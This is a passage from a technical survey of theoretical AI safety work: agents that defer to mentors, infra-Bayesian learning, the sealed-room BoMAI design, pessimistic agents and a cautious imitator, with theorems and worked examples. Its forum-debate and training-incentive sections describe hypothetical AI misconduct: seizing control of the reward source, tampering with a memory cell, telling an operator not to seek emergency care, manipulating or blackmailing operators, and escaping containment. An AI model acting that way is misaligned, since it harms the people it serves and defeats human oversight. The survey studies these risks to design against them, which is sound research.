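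In the essay's example, averting the disaster requires entering the right string of n binary digits, and the agent has a fixed number of candidate strings on its list. The mentor adds and deletes digits at random, but recognises the right string when it reaches it and then submits it with probability above a fixed minimum. Finding the string this way takes about 2ⁿ steps, so if the chance of disaster is about n⁻⁵ per step, the mentor almost certainly fails for large n. The agent can go directly to the strings on its list and use the mentor to check them, which keeps its chance of disaster to order n^(−1/4). This bound falls slowly, only tenfold when the string is 10,000 times longer. But the example shows that an agent can succeed where its mentor alone would fail, provided the mentor can recognise a good plan and does no lasting damage in safe states.

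### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Realizability is hard to satisfy in the physical world, where an exact model would have to include the behaviour of every person the agent meets. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents *infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy's later work with Alexander Appel, as an answer to this problem. It allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. For each prediction, a hypothesis gives a *credal set*, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. A household robot's hypothesis could then be precise about how cups fall but leave how people move mostly unspecified.

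Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies a simpler case, in which the learner only predicts and each hypothesis is a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. The learner also predicts a set, which is correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the worst-case number of mistakes over n predictions stays bounded, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n.

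Incomplete hypotheses can be much harder to tell apart than complete ones. Suppose one of 1,000 questions always has the answer 1, while the others can have the answer 0 or 1. Each answer of 0 eliminates only one candidate for the special question, so an adversary can force the learner to make 999 mistakes. With 1,000 ordinary deterministic hypotheses, a forecaster would make at most nine mistakes.

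*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved regret bounds for an agent that chooses among slot machine levers with credal sets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a much broader class of problems. At each round, the environment can choose any distribution in the credal set for the agent's action, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Realizability now requires only that the environment always stay within the sets of at least one hypothesis.

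Regret also needs a new standard. An action's value under a hypothesis is its expected reward under the worst distribution that hypothesis allows, and regret measures how far the agent's reward falls short of the highest such value. Suppose a true hypothesis allows button A to pay 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and button B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. A guarantees an average of 0.4 and B only 0.2, so the agent must earn close to 0.4 per press. If the list also contains a true hypothesis that B pays with a probability of at least 0.8, the agent must earn close to 0.8. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) acknowledges that this worst-case standard is easier to meet than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. But Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, in some problems of this kind, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially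 with the length of an episode.

Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't work directly with sets, so Appel and Kosoy use a prediction market. Each bettor follows one hypothesis, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. For N hypotheses, the total prediction error, measured in squared Hellinger distance, is therefore at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 7.6.

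Predictions that are accurate in this sense can still overestimate the reward. If a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from a lever that actually gives 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits from such forecasts, which limits how long they can continue. The agent then chooses actions by weighing the reward it might lose against what it could learn about which hypotheses are true.

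For episodes of H steps in a world with S states and A actions, the total regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With H = S = 10, A = 2 and a hidden constant of 1, this bound averages about 0.45 per episode over a million episodes and 0.045 over 100 million, compared with a guaranteed reward of at most 1 per episode. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can also achieve regret of order √T. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning with worst-case expectations in a finite setting.

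Appel and Kosoy's theorem for reinforcement learning relaxes realizability, but it includes no mentor and assumes that the world restarts after every episode. An agent that falls into a trap loses at most the rest of that episode, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible mistakes that delegation was meant to prevent.

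## 2019: A boxed agent that cares only about the current episode

Appel and Kosoy's agent can recover from a fatal mistake because its world restarts after every episode. If only the regret calculation restarts, the reward lost to the same mistake can far exceed the measured regret. Suppose a controller runs a machine for 1,000 episodes, each worth up to 1 unit of reward, and acts perfectly except that it destroys the machine in episode 10. The mistake loses at most 1 unit if the world resets and up to 991 if it doesn't. Even without a reset, the total regret is at most 1, because no policy could earn anything with a broken machine.

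Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, also use episodes without resets, but to limit what an agent has reason to do. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), remembers every earlier episode, and the outside world continues from one episode to the next. But BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, and it runs in a sealed room, so its actions can't affect the outside world until the episode ends.

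### Why a sealed room removes the motive

An agent that maximises reward over its whole life has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes how AIXI would come to do this. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This is true, so the hypothesis will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would let AIXI control the key and anyone who might interfere, AIXI would then follow it.

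BoMAI shares a room with a human operator. It acts by displaying a short text on a screen, and the operator replies with another text and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

The operator may later act on BoMAI's advice, but by then BoMAI has received all its rewards for the episode, so gaining power outside can't increase the total it maximises. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *unambitious*. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, whereas BoMAI's operator reads every answer but can't act on it outside until the scoring is over. The operator is there to judge tasks that nobody knows how to write a program to score, such as proposing a research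 agenda, and not as a safety measure.

The argument requires a room that lets no information out. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the shells. A metal cage blocks radio waves, and the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build the room.

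### A mentor who does the exploring

BoMAI chooses how to act in each episode as follows:

1. It picks the world-model with the highest posterior weight.
2. It calculates how much information it would expect to gain, about both the world and the mentor's policy, if a human mentor controlled the episode.
3. With probability min(1, η × expected information gain), it hands the whole episode to the mentor, who is a different person from the operator. The designer sets the constant η.
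4. Otherwise, it follows the plan that maximises the episode's expected reward according to the model from step 1.

Like Inq, BoMAI explores more when it expects to learn more, but it leaves the exploring to a human mentor. Suppose two world-models are equally likely and an episode with the mentor would reveal which is true. The expected information gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so with η = 0.5 the mentor takes over with probability 0.35. Once one model has a weight of 0.99, the expected gain is 0.056 nats and the probability falls to 0.028.

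The first theorem limits how often this happens. Let pᵢ be the probability that the mentor controls episode i, w(μ) the prior weight of the true world-model, and w(πʰ) the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. Let Ent(w) be the entropy of the prior, which measures BoMAI's initial uncertainty and must be finite. Then

E[Σ pᵢ²] ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) · w(μ)).

The square appears because pᵢ enters an episode's expected information gain twice. The mentor takes over with probability pᵢ, and BoMAI gains the information only if that happens. Since pᵢ is at most η times the gain, the gain is at least pᵢ/η, and the episode's expected contribution is at least pᵢ²/η. Under BoMAI's own beliefs, these contributions can't add up to more than its initial uncertainty. Dividing by the prior weights turns this bound on an average over all hypotheses into a bound for the true ones, as in the proof about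 self-optimizing policies.

With 1,000 equally likely combinations of world-model and mentor policy and η = 1, the bound is about 6,900. The mentor therefore controls, on average, at most about 83,000 of the first million episodes and 830,000 of the first 100 million. The mentor's share of episodes tends to zero, though the theorem puts no limit on the total.

The second main result is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would. More exactly, for any ε > 0, its expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than ε in only finitely many episodes, with probability 1. The proof compares four quantities:

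true reward of BoMAI's plan ≈ predicted reward of BoMAI's plan ≥ predicted reward of the mentor's policy ≈ true reward of the mentor's policy.

The first step holds because the most probable model's on-policy predictions converge to the truth. The middle step holds because BoMAI picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. For the last step, suppose the model kept mispredicting what the mentor would achieve. An episode with the mentor would then be informative, so the probability of exploring would not tend to zero, contradicting the first theorem.

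A dogmatic prior can stop a Bayesian planner from ever testing a false threat, but BoMAI has a mentor who tests it instead. The effects of any action that neither of them tries remain unknown, so the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will match the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better, because they suspect that no person comes close to learning everything they could from their observations.

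BoMAI can also do permanent damage and still satisfy the theorem. Suppose it is at the box with two buttons and gives a weight of 0.51 to the model in which button B doubles the reward and 0.49 to the one in which B breaks the box. It plans with only the most probable model, so it presses B in the first episode it controls. If the box breaks, the mentor couldn't earn anything from then on either, so BoMAI still counts as matching the mentor. Kosoy's delegating agent would have asked before pressing. BoMAI has no such check on individual actions, and its safety depends on having no motive to cause harm outside the room.

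### The memory cell

BoMAI plans with a model of the world, so the sealed room removes the motive only if that model represents the room correctly. A model can predict accurately without doing so. In one model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number a certain memory cell in the computer holds later. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, the two models predict the same rewards, so even 10,000 episodes don't change the odds between them.

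The two models imply different actions for BoMAI. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, but BoMAI could trick the operator into starting a process outside that has a 90 per cent chance of setting the stored rewards to 1. The trick achieves nothing under the first model but is worth at least 0.9 per step under the second, so BoMAI would attempt it if it believed the second. The evidence can't distinguish between the models, so which one BoMAI favours depends on its prior. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram isn't enough to establish how an agent will behave, because the agent also has to believe that the diagram is correct.

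The remedy is a prior that favours models in which the outside world doesn't change during an episode. Each world-model is a program that alternates between two phases. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory to compute what has happened outside, but it can't output rewards. During an episode, it must produce observations and rewards using only ℓ cells of working memory. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

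The contents of the room can be in only finitely many states, so a model can track them with limited memory. A model in which the current rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving has to compute those later events before it outputs the rewards, which should take extra memory cells. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of ten billion.

### Eventual benignity and its price

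Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that the current episode's actions can't affect through events outside the room. The model based on what the operator enters is benign, but the one based on the memory cell is not. Their *Space Requirements Assumption* is that every non-benign model that predicts the whole future accurately enough under BoMAI's own policy uses more memory during an episode than the true model does.

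Given this assumption, the Eventual Benignity theorem states that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models tends to 1 as β tends to 0. The proof has three parts:

- With probability 1, BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes accurate enough for the assumption to apply.
- By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- If β is small enough, a model that needs more memory than the true one is unlikely to become the most probable.

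For the last part, if the true model starts with 100 times the combined weight of all the models that need more memory, the chance that they ever overtake it is at most 1 per cent. This protection applies from the first episode. The delay arises because an inaccurate model may not be benign even if it uses little memory, and the theorem doesn't limit how long BoMAI might plan with such a model.

A small β also makes the true model harder to learn. Suppose the true model would have a prior weight of one in a million without the memory penalty. β must then be about one in 100 million to give it 100 times the combined weight of all the models that need more memory. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, the penalty reduces its prior weight by a factor of 10^8,000, and the bound on exploration grows by the same factor. The bound is still finite, but it is too large to limit exploration over any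 period that matters in practice.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for their assumption on a public leaderboard of game-playing programs. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median and used the width of its largest layer as a measure of memory. The widths were 8 to 24 for environments described by two to four numbers, 64 to 128 for those described by six to eleven, and 400 and 1,600 for two described by 24. The trend is clear but irregular, and the networks were only the smallest that people had submitted. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data for this.

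### The 2019 forum debate

In 2019, Cohen posted an early version of the proposal on an online forum, in a post now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and divided $365 in prizes among eight comments. That version penalised computing time instead of memory. Christiano objected that a program could avoid most of the penalty by storing a table of predictions for the early episodes, so the penalty would have no effect until long after BoMAI had become extremely capable. Cohen accepted the point and changed the prior, and by 2020 he had replaced that prior with one that penalised memory.

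Christiano also asked why a theorem about the limit needed a special prior. To act on the memory-cell model, BoMAI must expect a result that the true model doesn't predict. Each such attempt lowers the false model's weight, so BoMAI can make only finitely many. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on BoMAI trying dangerous plans and learning from their failure. Christiano agreed that this was a better goal, but doubted that the theorem achieved it. He thought many things besides memory cells could cause similar trouble, and that the theorem excluded them only because it ignored everything that happens in a finite time.

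Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about that early period. BoMAI would quickly learn that its rewards stop when the door opens, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. They expect it to learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, which it never observes directly.

The largest prize, $120, went to the commenter Wei Dai for a version of Christiano's argument about simulated beings. Cohen thought BoMAI had some protection because it plans with only its most probable model. Malign hypotheses with a combined weight of one tenth might take over an agent that follows a mixture, but a minority has no influence on BoMAI. Christiano answered that the most probable model might itself be malign. Cohen estimated a one-in-five chance that such models would dominate under his original prior, and conceded that this was too high.

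Another commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a model that steers BoMAI without making any observed errors. It correctly predicts rewards for the mentor's actions and for one other action that it selects, and it predicts 0 for everything else. As long as the selected action is at least as good as the mentor's best, BoMAI takes it and never tests the false zeros. Cohen replied that if the model selects actions for their effects outside the box, it must compute those effects, and his assumption about computation rules out such a model. Otherwise, he said, the model is benign. His reply depends on that assumption, which nobody has proved.

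### An operator who can be persuaded

BoMAI maximises the reward the operator gives, so a convincing answer is as good as a correct one. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. When the correct answer is yes, giving it would make the operator leave and stop BoMAI's rewards, so BoMAI has an incentive to say no. Cohen conceded that BoMAI suits only tasks an operator can judge without leaving. Wei Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, which would remove the incentive to prolong the episode.

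Cohen mainly answered that people can correct for bad advice by trial and error. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside, and return better able to judge the next one. Christiano was not satisfied, because he thought someone who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted advisers.

The operator could also come to harm. Cohen originally called his agent "benign", and Wei Dai objected that it would manipulate the operator's mind if that were the easiest way to get the maximum reward. The operator might then leave with persuasive but harmful ideas and spread them. Cohen agreed that the theorem doesn't protect the operator, and changed the title. But he thought a catastrophe was unlikely, because BoMAI has no reason to choose ideas that spread or to help the operator gain power. He suggested adding a second person who watches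 the operator and can end the episode. Wei Dai replied that designers who patch each form of manipulation and try again are more likely to run into a catastrophic one than designers who abandon the design after the first failure.

Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage in the outside world unless it received a high reward. They think the threat would lack credibility, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

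### Whether the box would hold

One participant in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion argued that BoMAI's safety really came from how easily it could manipulate the operator. On this view, if BoMAI can get full reward that way, it has no need to attempt anything harder, so making the operator more resistant would make escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed, and said that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world if and only if the box is secure. He accepted that the setup would be unsafe if the box could leak, even if rewards were easy to get.

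The participant doubted that anyone could build such a box, since a very capable system might know more physics than its designers. Cohen replied that he was willing to rely on a proof of physical impossibility, even though the proof would depend on current physics. In practice, isolation has failed against methods that require no unknown physics. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) investigates a July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated agents reached real systems.

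Another participant expected the owners themselves to remove the restrictions, because a system with continuous access to the world would be more useful. Cohen answered that owners who believed the restrictions prevented human extinction would keep them, and that his algorithm did not add to the pressure to take risks.

### Removing the incentive during training

Two later methods try to remove incentives to tamper or scheme across steps without using a sealed room. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, train an agent on a supervisor's approval of its actions. At each step, the agent takes one action but requests approval for another, drawn independently from the same policy.

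For example, suppose the supervisor gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the system records. Under ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and honest work scores 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers a fifth of the time, the false bonus raises both average scores by 2, to 3 for honest work and 2 for tampering, so training still favours honest work. This fails if tampering can raise the score of some actions more than others.

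*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans that spread over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit and rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. Suppose a language model writes tests for a program and then the program itself. If the tests are trivial, the program always passes, and if they are serious, it passes 60 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on the final result therefore favours trivial tests. If the overseer scores trivial tests 0.2 and serious ones 0.9, and later success earns the first step nothing, training favours serious tests. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, but must be able to judge which steps look worthwhile. The agent may therefore miss good plans whose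 early steps the overseer undervalues.

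## 2020–2022: Pessimistic agents and an imitator that asks when its models disagree

In the example of the box with two buttons, BoMAI ignored the world-model in which pressing B breaks the box, because that model had a weight of 0.49 and another had 0.51. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that takes both models into account.

Their *pessimistic agent* collects world-models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It values each policy at the lowest expected reward predicted by any model in this set, and follows the policy with the highest such value. With β = 0.95, the set contains both models of the box. Pressing B could earn nothing, while pressing A earns 0.5 in either model, so the agent presses A. The design reverses Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which assumes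 the best case to encourage exploration.

A pessimist would never find out whether B is better, so a mentor does the exploring. At each step, the agent decides as follows whether to make a query:

1. It draws a world-model and a hypothesis about the mentor's policy, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. It calculates the value of letting such a mentor act in such a world from now on.
3. It adds a random positive number to the worst-case value of its own best policy.
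4. If the mentor's value is higher than this sum, or if its own worst-case value is zero, it hands the choice to the mentor.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a mentor who always presses A and one who always presses B, and draws the random number uniformly between 0 and 2. The mentor looks better only if the agent draws the B-pressing mentor and the world where B yields 1, which happens with probability 0.255. The mentor's advantage is then 0.5, which exceeds the random number a quarter of the time, so the agent queries with probability 0.064.

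Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the query probability tends to zero and the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy have positive prior weight, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. The theorem compares the two policies from the position the agent has reached, and gives no upper bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

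### Events without precedent

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world-model that matches μ until E happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. The agent's class of world-models has to include μ_E, which it does if the class contains every model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and a program within similar limits can recognise E. Then

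probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

The designers don't have to define E, or even think of it. They only have to trust the mentor not to cause it.

The model μ_E works like the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, because no observation before E can reduce its weight relative to that of the truth. As long as μ_E is in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, queries the mentor. The model can leave the set only if the truth also loses most of its weight, which is unlikely. As with BoMAI, the mentor can still test a false threat.

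The required pessimism can be extreme. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps, which would raise the weight of the truth. But this can't change the ratio of μ_E's weight to the truth's, so if that ratio is one in a million, β must still be at least 0.99999999.

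For a fixed β, the bound covers an event only if its punishing model has a weight above 1 − β. The models' weights add up to at most 1, so with β = 0.95 the bound covers fewer than 20 of them. But one broad event can include many narrow ones. If a program within the limits can recognise actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes one.

This still doesn't make the agent act like its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Cohen and Hutter show that, for any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Someone watching the choices eventually becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had made every choice. This is consistent with the safety theorem because the mentor may make the choice that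 finally convinces the observer.

### An imitator that underestimates

A designer who wants events to unfold as they would under the mentor can dispense with reward and copy the mentor's probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* applies pessimism to this task. The imitator needs no model of the world, only a finite or countable list of hypotheses about the mentor. The mentor may act at random, and the mentor's choices and the world's responses may both depend on the entire history. Nothing ever resets, even during training. Cohen and colleagues define the imitator's behaviour at each step as follows:

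1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It forms a *top set* of every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With the remaining probability, θ, it makes a query and the mentor chooses the action.
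5. It updates the weights only after a query, using the mentor's action.

The imitator takes action a by itself with probability min π(a), where the minimum is over all π in the top set, and θ = 1 − Σ min π(a), summed over all actions.

For example, suppose an imitator is learning to drive and has three hypotheses about what the mentor would do at an amber light:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of braking | Probability of accelerating |
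|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reckless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With α = 0.01, a hypothesis ranked last needs a weight of at least 0.01, so all three are in the top set. The lowest probabilities in that set are 0.05 for braking and 0.10 for accelerating, and the imitator queries with the remaining probability of 0.85. If the mentor brakes, the weights become 0.805, 0.192 and 0.003, and the reckless hypothesis drops out of the top set. At the next amber light, the imitator brakes with probability 0.60, accelerates with probability 0.10 and queries with probability 0.30.

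If the moderate hypothesis is true, the car brakes at the second light with probability 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.78, counting the mentor's choices after queries. This is 1.3 times the mentor's own probability. The car accelerates with probability 0.22, compared with the mentor's 0.40. Whenever the true hypothesis is in the top set, no action's total probability exceeds 1 + θ times the mentor's. The proofs of the strongest theorems depend on this inequality.

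It also protects the chemical plant, where the operator was certain to close the valve but the probability of this was 0.01 under the malign hypothesis. The imitator closes the valve by itself with probability 0.01, never leaves it open by itself, and queries the operator 99 per cent of the time.

Kosoy's delegating agent would also have queried here, but not if the operator made the fatal mistake once in a billion alarms. In that case, the imitator would leave the valve open with a total probability of at most two in a billion. Kosoy accepted this difference in an online discussion with Cohen, and explained that her agent needs stronger assumptions about its mentor's safety because it has to outperform the mentor.

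### Five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy and m the number of actions. The first theorem bounds the expected sum, over all time, of the cubes of the query probabilities:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = m(24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator may therefore keep making queries forever, but the probability of a query must tend to zero. The other theorems use the same quantity s. In the table, p is the probability that some event B happens within t steps if the mentor always acts, and x = t²s/(27p).

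| Theorem | Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected sum of θ³ | s |
| 2 | Probability that the truth ever leaves the top set | α/w |
| 3 | Expected sum of the cubed distance between the imitator's own action probabilities and the mentor's | s/(1 − α/w) |
| 4 | KL divergence between the imitator's histories and the mentor's over t steps | s^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w) |
| 5 | Probability that B happens when the imitator acts and the truth stays in the top set | t²s/(ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³ |

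Theorems 3 and 4 also assume that the truth stays in the top set and require α to be less than w. The distance in Theorem 3 is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

An imitator that always queried would satisfy every theorem except the first, so the results are useful only in combination. But Theorem 1's limit on queries can be very large. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the truth stays in the top set with probability at least 0.99, but s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Since no query probability exceeds 1, Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a query at every step for the first 4.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, or about 150 million years at one step per second.

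### Why the queries become rarer

The proof starts with a passive forecaster who sees every action the mentor takes. Cohen and colleagues show that if this forecaster averages only the n most probable hypotheses, using their posterior weights, the expected total squared error is at most 6/w + 3. The full mixture's bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The top-n average has a larger bound because the hypotheses in it can change after every observation.

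The average over the top n hypotheses and the average over the top n − 1 both become accurate, and they differ only by the hypothesis ranked n. If that hypothesis has at least a fraction α of the combined weight, it must become accurate too, though its squared error may be larger by a factor of order 1/α². At most 1/α hypotheses can meet this condition at once, and their errors add up to at most (24/w + 12)/α³.

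Every hypothesis in the top set therefore eventually gives almost the same probabilities as the mentor. The lowest probabilities then add up to nearly 1, which leaves little probability for queries. For the passive forecaster, the expected sum of the squares of the missing probabilities is at most s.

The imitator sees the mentor's action only after a query, which happens with probability θ. A disagreement of size θ therefore adds θ × θ² to the expected total, which is why θ is cubed in Theorem 1. The hypotheses could keep disagreeing if there were no queries, but their disagreement causes the imitator to query the mentor.

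Theorem 2 has a separate, shorter proof. The expected value of the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight never rises, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of w/α is at most α/w. The truth stays in the top set unless the reciprocal grows that much.

### Why whole histories matter

In a world that never restarts, errors that shrink to zero can still add up to a disaster. Suppose a driver has one car and a probability of 1/(t + 1) of crashing at step t, while the mentor would never crash. The error tends to zero and the sum of its cubes is finite. But the driver has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving 99 steps, and will eventually crash with probability 1.

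Theorem 3 alone would not rule out such a driver, but the inequality does, because it multiplies the mentor's probabilities by 1 + θ. If the mentor never takes the action that causes the crash, the product is zero, so the imitator never takes it either. The imitator errs only by taking an action too rarely when it acts by itself, and it makes up the difference by querying the mentor.

The factors multiply over a whole history, so the imitator can make a particular sequence of events at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θₜ) times as likely as the mentor would. This product is less than e raised to the sum of the query probabilities. If that sum is 3, an event with a one in a million chance under the mentor has at most about a 20 in a million chance under the imitator.

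Theorem 4 bounds the total KL divergence from the imitator's histories to the mentor's, which would be infinite if the imitator could cause something that the mentor never would. The bound grows in proportion to t^(2/3), so it is weaker than the fixed bound for passive prediction, though the average divergence per step tends to zero.

Theorem 5 is harder to prove because Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and a rare event might occur mainly in histories with unusually many queries. The bound therefore falls very slowly as p falls, roughly as 1 divided by the cube of ln(1/p). With the same numbers as before and 1,000 steps, it drops below 1 only when p is below about 10^(−7,300,000). A cruder argument gives a much stronger bound here, since each factor is at most 2 and the imitator can therefore make the event at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times as likely. Both bounds are too weak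 for high-stakes uses such as running a chemical plant.

The theorem doesn't assume a limit on how bad an event can be, whereas earlier guarantees for imitators, including DAgger's, require a bounded loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that a loss function should allow rarer events to be much worse. People keep the chance of devastating events below 1 per cent, so a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent should worry us far more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

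### A travel agency with fussy clients

The paper's toy experiment needs far fewer queries than the theorem allows. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she specifies whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes, and a photogenic setting. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses about the mentor. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a restaurant lacks one.

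With α = 10⁻¹⁴, Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It queried the mentor an average of 487 times per run, with a spread of 53, and no client ever quit. Clients ask for a restaurant in only three steps out of eight, so the imitator queried the mentor on about 4 per cent of requests.

After 1,000 steps of one run, they examined a possible recommendation for the second client. The most probable hypothesis gave it a probability of 0.22, but others in the top set gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator therefore had a 0.11 probability of choosing it without help.

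If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, Theorem 1 gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this experiment. The actual number of queries is close to what a simple calculation predicts. If a client wants a feature two times in three, each query about that client gives an average of a third of a bit of evidence for 2/3 over 1/3. Reducing a rival hypothesis's weight by a factor of 10¹⁴ takes 46.5 bits, or about 140 queries per client and 420 for all three. Halving α would therefore add about three queries per client but multiply the theorem's bound by eight.

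The toy problem is easy because every query about a client tests all the rival hypotheses about that client at once. It also satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. Sixty clients are too few to rule out the possibility that each client has a 5 per cent chance of quitting.

### What the imitator needs

Cohen and colleagues consider the realizability assumption one of the main weaknesses of their results, because a program's model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely produces certain bad events, the imitator will rarely produce them either, but they don't prove this.

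The designer also has to choose α without knowing w. If α is too large, the top set may exclude the true model, and if too small, the imitator makes too many queries. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below w but can't offer general advice on estimating w. When α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound on queries grows with the fourth power of 1/w. They aren't sure whether a better rate is possible.

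Training can reduce the problem. If the mentor acts for the first N steps, the true hypothesis's posterior weight after those steps can serve as its new prior weight, w. Raising w from 0.01 to 0.5 and setting α to 0.005 would reduce the bound from 4.8 × 10¹⁵ to about 10⁹. If half the weight is on hypotheses that are clearly wrong about the next action, one observation nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight. But if each false hypothesis makes its only wrong prediction at a different step, that weight hardly rises.

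Theorems 4 and 5 require the world and the mentor to be *fair*, meaning that the effect of an action doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the mentor chose it. Cohen and colleagues argue that imitation has no clear purpose if identical actions have different effects. Kosoy raises the practical difficulty that a person taking an action and a machine taking the same action are physically different events. If a client can tell from the speed of a reply that a program wrote it, even a perfect copy of the mentor's words might have a different effect. Kosoy adds that a malign hypothesis might exploit such a difference.

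The mentor must also be available indefinitely. A query probability of 1/√t, which is consistent with Theorem 1, leads to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million. Frequent interruptions also burden the mentor. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Hoque and co-authors in which the imitator keeps querying until its estimated error is well below the level that triggered the queries. This requires more queries in total but fewer interruptions.

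The theorems assume that queries are answered without delay, but in an emergency, waiting for an answer may cause harm. Christiano worries that many systems could stop to ask for help at the same time.

### How many queries can a malign hypothesis force?

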